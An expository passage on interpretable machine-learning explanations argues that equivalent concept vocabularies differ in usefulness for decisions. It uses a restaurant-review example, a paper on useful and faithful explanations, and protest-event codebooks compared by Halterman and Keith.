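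Equivalent vocabularies aren't equally useful for every purpose. The owner can hire a better waiter, which improves service without changing the food. In the other vocabulary, the same decision changes both concepts, so neither weight alone gives the effect of the hire. That explanation is still correct, but the owner has to translate it back into food and service before acting on it.

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proposes a formal standard for accepting several explanations. Each must be useful, meaning a model given the explanation predicts almost as well as possible, and faithful, meaning it is close to the true explanation. Usefulness is easy to measure, but "would recommend" easily passes if researchers check nothing else. Measuring faithfulness requires knowing the true explanation, which is possible for an invented rule about restaurants but not for real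 reviews.

A stated purpose gives a stricter test of a vocabulary. A booking site that only wants to predict ratings can use "would recommend", and a site that wants to know what diners write about can use "comments on the service". Neither helps an owner decide whether to spend money on the kitchen or the waiters. The model whose only concept is food is also unsuitable for that decision, because it is wrong about the benefit of a better chef even if it predicts well.

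The definitions of protest can fail in the same way. One of the codebooks that Halterman and Keith compare counts a demonstration in favour of a policy as "diplomatic cooperation", another codes it as a "rally", and a third excludes it. All three choices are defensible in general. But suppose a researcher studies whether protests reduce a government's vote, using a definition that includes rallies supporting the government. The two kinds of event could have opposite effects that cancel out, like praise and complaints about service, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that protests make no difference.
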